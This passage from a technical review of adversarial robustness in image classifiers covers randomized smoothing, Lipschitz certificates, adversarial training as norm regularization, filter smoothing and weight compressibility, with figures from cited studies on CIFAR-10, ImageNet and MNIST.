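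Randomized smoothing, the other leading method for ℓ2 certificates according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), makes a function smooth after training. Like Shah and Raj's certification of R-Blur, it takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, here with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging over the noise smooths out sharp jumps in the original classifier, however rough it is. If p is the share of votes for a class and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as the image changes. The certificate is

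(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 percent, it is 0.64 (own calculation). More noise gives a smoother function but makes the pictures harder to classify.

The randomized method in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) certifies 44.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.75. On ImageNet, it certifies 32.7 percent at 1.5 and 24.8 percent at 2. Both ImageNet percentages are higher than LipNeXt's at the smaller distance of 1, so the extra computation for voting adds a good deal of protection on ImageNet.

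### Certified and measured robustness

The certified figures are for much weaker attacks than the best results of adversarial training, although the two look close. The most robust CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier keeps about 75 percent accuracy when every pixel may change by up to 8/255, which allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.42 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 2/255, and one of 0.14 covers them only up to about 0.65/255, less than a single brightness level (own calculations).

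Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, since an image may be safe well beyond its certificate, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since a better attack may succeed. For example, RobustBench lists a network with 44.78 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. An attack adapted to the network's unusual activation function lowered this to 42.25 percent, just below the top-ranked network's 42.66 percent.

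Further progress with either approach seems to require much more computation or data. Brau and colleagues describe an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 74 percent robust accuracy, whose training took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A scaling law fitted to such networks predicts a maximum robust accuracy of about 90 percent, and reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. For Lipschitz-constrained networks, doubling the training data adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

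Certificates can fail if the software doesn't match the mathematics. A common algorithm for estimating a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified distance too large. Brau and colleagues cite a test in which one certifier certified 98.42 percent of MNIST images as safe at a distance of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on many of them. Rounding can also invalidate certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier. The certifier's proof assumed exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. Murray's method accounts for the rounding and still takes only milliseconds per image.

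### The images leave room for a smooth classifier

If images of different classes lay too close together, a classifier might not be able to be both smooth and accurate. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether this was the case in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table compares the smallest distances with the usual attack limits. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

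| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual ℓ∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In every dataset, the gap between classes is more than twice the attack limit, so perturbations within that limit can't make two images from different classes identical.

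Yang and colleagues then proved that a smooth, robust and accurate classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart. It gives an image the label of the nearest class, measured by the distance to that class's closest member. An unperturbed image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation shorter than r keeps the image within r of its own class and more than r from the others, so the label stays the same. The classifier's scores are these distances divided by r, so they change at a rate of at most 1/r. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or 27/255, which is more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size.

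The theorem shows that the classifier exists, but not how to learn it. The construction requires knowing where all the images of each class lie, including images nobody has collected yet. In practice, adversarially trained networks do much better on the training images than on new ones, both with and without an attack. Yang and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for two adversarial training methods. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) also conclude that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and that the amount of training data is very important.

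### Adversarial training reduces the local constant

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, connect the standard defence to local smoothness. Within the linear region around an image x, a perturbation δ changes the scores by J(x)δ, where J(x) is the gradient matrix introduced earlier. Among perturbations of a given ℓ2 norm, the one that changes the scores most points along the leading right singular vector of J(x), and the corresponding singular value is the rate of change. The singular values of J(x) describe the network's response at one image, and are distinct from the singular values of the image itself and of the weight matrices.

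PGD finds that direction much as the power method, a standard algorithm for computing a leading singular vector, does. The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by J and then by Jᵀ. Similarly, each PGD step passes the perturbed image forward through the network and the gradient backward. Roth and colleagues proved that training against such attacks is equivalent to penalizing the largest singular value of J(x) at the training images. The proof assumes that all the perturbed images lie in one linear region, that the attack takes very large steps before projecting back, and that it maximizes the change in the scores instead of the usual loss.

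Real adversarial training doesn't meet these conditions exactly, so they also compared training methods on CIFAR-10. One method penalized the largest singular value of J(x) directly, without training on attacked images. Another penalized the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. They set the strength of both penalties to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training, then tested the networks with ten-step attacks.

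Adversarial training and the penalty on J(x) made the networks about equally robust, and both greatly reduced the local singular values at 200 test images. The penalty on the weight matrices barely changed these values and gave little protection. This is good evidence that reducing the local rate of change causes robustness, because the penalty on J(x) changed that rate directly. However, a ten-step attack is fairly weak, and J(x) here describes the features before the final layer, not the margins.

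Both successful methods also enlarged the linear regions around real images but not around images of random pixels, so training had smoothed the function only near the data.

### A robust network can have a huge Lipschitz constant

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) seems to contradict the idea that smoothness protects a network against adversarial perturbations. Liang and Huang trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, both normally and with three kinds of adversarial training. They then measured the ℓ∞ norm of every layer, which is the most that the layer can amplify an ℓ∞ perturbation. The adversarially trained networks had norms at least as large as those of the normally trained ones.

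They also tried to make ordinary networks robust by shrinking the norms of their layers. At perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to almost zero whichever method they used. At 1/255, an unregularized ResNet-18 had 37.0 percent accuracy under the attack. The strongest weight decay reduced this to 28.2 percent, and the strongest version of their own norm penalty reduced it to 20.0 percent. Capping the layers' singular values at 1.5 raised accuracy to 43.2 percent, but a stricter cap of 0.5 lowered it to 35.2 percent.

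Three quantities need separating here:

local constant ≤ global constant ≤ product of the layer norms

The certificate requires only the local constant. Constrained networks work because a small product forces the local constant to be small. A large product still allows the local constant to take any value below it.

Liang and Huang proved that both gaps can be arbitrarily large. A simple network shows this for the product. Two hidden units each compute ReLU(1000x), and the output layer multiplies both results by 1,000 and subtracts one from the other. Both layers have large norms, but the output is always zero, so the Lipschitz constant is zero.

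The gap between the global and the local constant is more important for robustness. Suppose an image is a single number, all dogs are at −1, all cats are at 1, and the sign of a score decides the label. One classifier uses the score x, and another uses 1000x, cut off at −1 and 1. The two classifiers agree on the label of every input, and their shared boundary is at a distance of 1 from every image. But the global constant is 1 for the first score and 1,000 for the second. For a single score, the certificate is its absolute value divided by L, so the global certificate is 1 for the first classifier and only 0.001 for the second. The second score is steep only near the boundary and flat around the images, so a local certificate recovers almost the full distance (own calculations).

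A robust network therefore doesn't need a small global constant. For any two-class classifier, the distance to the decision boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a score that is smooth everywhere. Brau and colleagues point out that this distance changes at a rate of exactly 1 almost everywhere and is the largest radius that can be certified. So a robust classifier always has a smooth score with a wide margin, though the network may not compute that score.

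Liang and Huang suggest that limiting the global constant can reduce accuracy because it restricts which functions a network can represent. Their example is 1/x between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches 4 in magnitude, so no function with a constant of 1 can fit it. This is less of a problem for a classifier, which can divide all its scores by 4 without changing a label. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that ReLU networks with residual connections and a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant. Constrained networks may therefore lose accuracy more because they are difficult to train than because of the constraint itself.

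Rescaling also helps explain why shrinking the weights gives so little protection. In an 11-layer ReLU network without biases or normalization, halving every weight divides the product of the layer norms by 2,048, but it divides every score and margin by the same factor, so the decision boundary doesn't move (own calculation). Batch normalization largely cancels any change in the overall size of the preceding convolution's weights, so the norm of that layer can change a great deal while the network's function stays almost the same.

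Liang and Huang also attacked an early Lipschitz-constrained network. Its accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 was 8.4 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. The design limits the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, and this attack allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length several times the radius that such networks typically certify. The result is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it shows that a small certified radius gives little protection against larger attacks.

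### Smooth filters

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested another kind of smoothness, that of the first-layer filters. A filter is smooth if its neighbouring weights are similar, which makes it respond weakly to high frequencies. The filters of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 looked smoother than those of an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues therefore smoothed the filters of trained CIFAR-10 networks, without retraining, by adding ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours to each weight.

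Smoothing with ρ = 1 raised the ordinary network's accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.03 from 0.3 to 8.6 percent and lowered its clean accuracy from 85.6 to 63.1 percent. But smoothing lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy under the same attack from 40.3 to 33.7 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters don't always make a network robust.

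Even the small gain is doubtful. When the attack limit tripled from 0.03 to 0.09, the smoothed ordinary network's accuracy fell only slightly, to 7.8 percent. If the network had become robust to small changes, we would expect larger ones to do much more damage. The attack may instead have failed on the same few images each time, for example because it found no useful gradient for them.

A smooth filter can amplify perturbations as much as a rough one. Apart from effects at the border, a 3×3 filter with a weight of 1 everywhere multiplies a flat change by 9 and a checkerboard change by 1. Alternating the signs of the weights like a checkerboard swaps these two factors. Both filters have a Lipschitz constant of 9 (own calculation). Smoothing changes which perturbations a filter amplifies, and an attacker can switch to those.

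Wang and colleagues also found CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly from their high frequencies alone but incorrectly from their low frequencies. When they separated large from small singular values instead, far fewer images showed this pattern. This is further evidence that an image's small singular values aren't interchangeable with its high frequencies.

### A steep spectrum in the weights

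Singular value decay also occurs in the weight matrices, and there a steep decay makes networks more vulnerable. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks whose layers one can compress because a few singular values or a few units hold most of the weight. The Frobenius norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. If k equal singular values make up the whole of it, each is

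‖W‖_F / √k

A layer with a Frobenius norm of 10 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if it has 100 equal singular values, and 5 if it has only four nonzero singular values, all equal (own calculations). Concentrating the same norm in fewer directions therefore makes the layer more sensitive along those directions.

To test this, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. They kept the layer's Frobenius norm fixed and penalized the sum of its singular values, which concentrates the norm in a few of them. As they increased the penalty, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the layer's leading singular directions, and the layer amplified them more relative to the image.

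The pattern was similar for several convolutional networks and for transformers. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones were still less robust than the others. The weakness also persisted when Barsbey and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and trained only a new final layer for CIFAR-10. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights made networks easier to attack with perturbations made for a single image, but not with universal ones. Compressible networks are probably more vulnerable to universal perturbations because their weights have a few dominant directions, which are the same for every image.

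These results support the link between smoothness and protection, since the networks with more sensitive layers were easier to fool. They seem harder to reconcile with Liang and Huang's finding that layer norms don't predict robustness. Across small networks whose layers differed in rank, Barsbey and colleagues' upper bound on the global constant correlated at 0.947 with the increase in loss under attack. They also report that such bounds correlate strongly with estimates of the local constant.

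Barsbey and colleagues mostly varied one property of the weights while keeping the architecture and training method fixed. A bound can then rank the networks correctly even if it is far too large, as long as it is too large by a similar factor for each network. Liang and Huang instead compared ordinary with adversarial training, which flattens the function around the images without necessarily shrinking any layer. This changes the ratio between the bound and the local constant, so the bound no longer ranks the networks by robustness.
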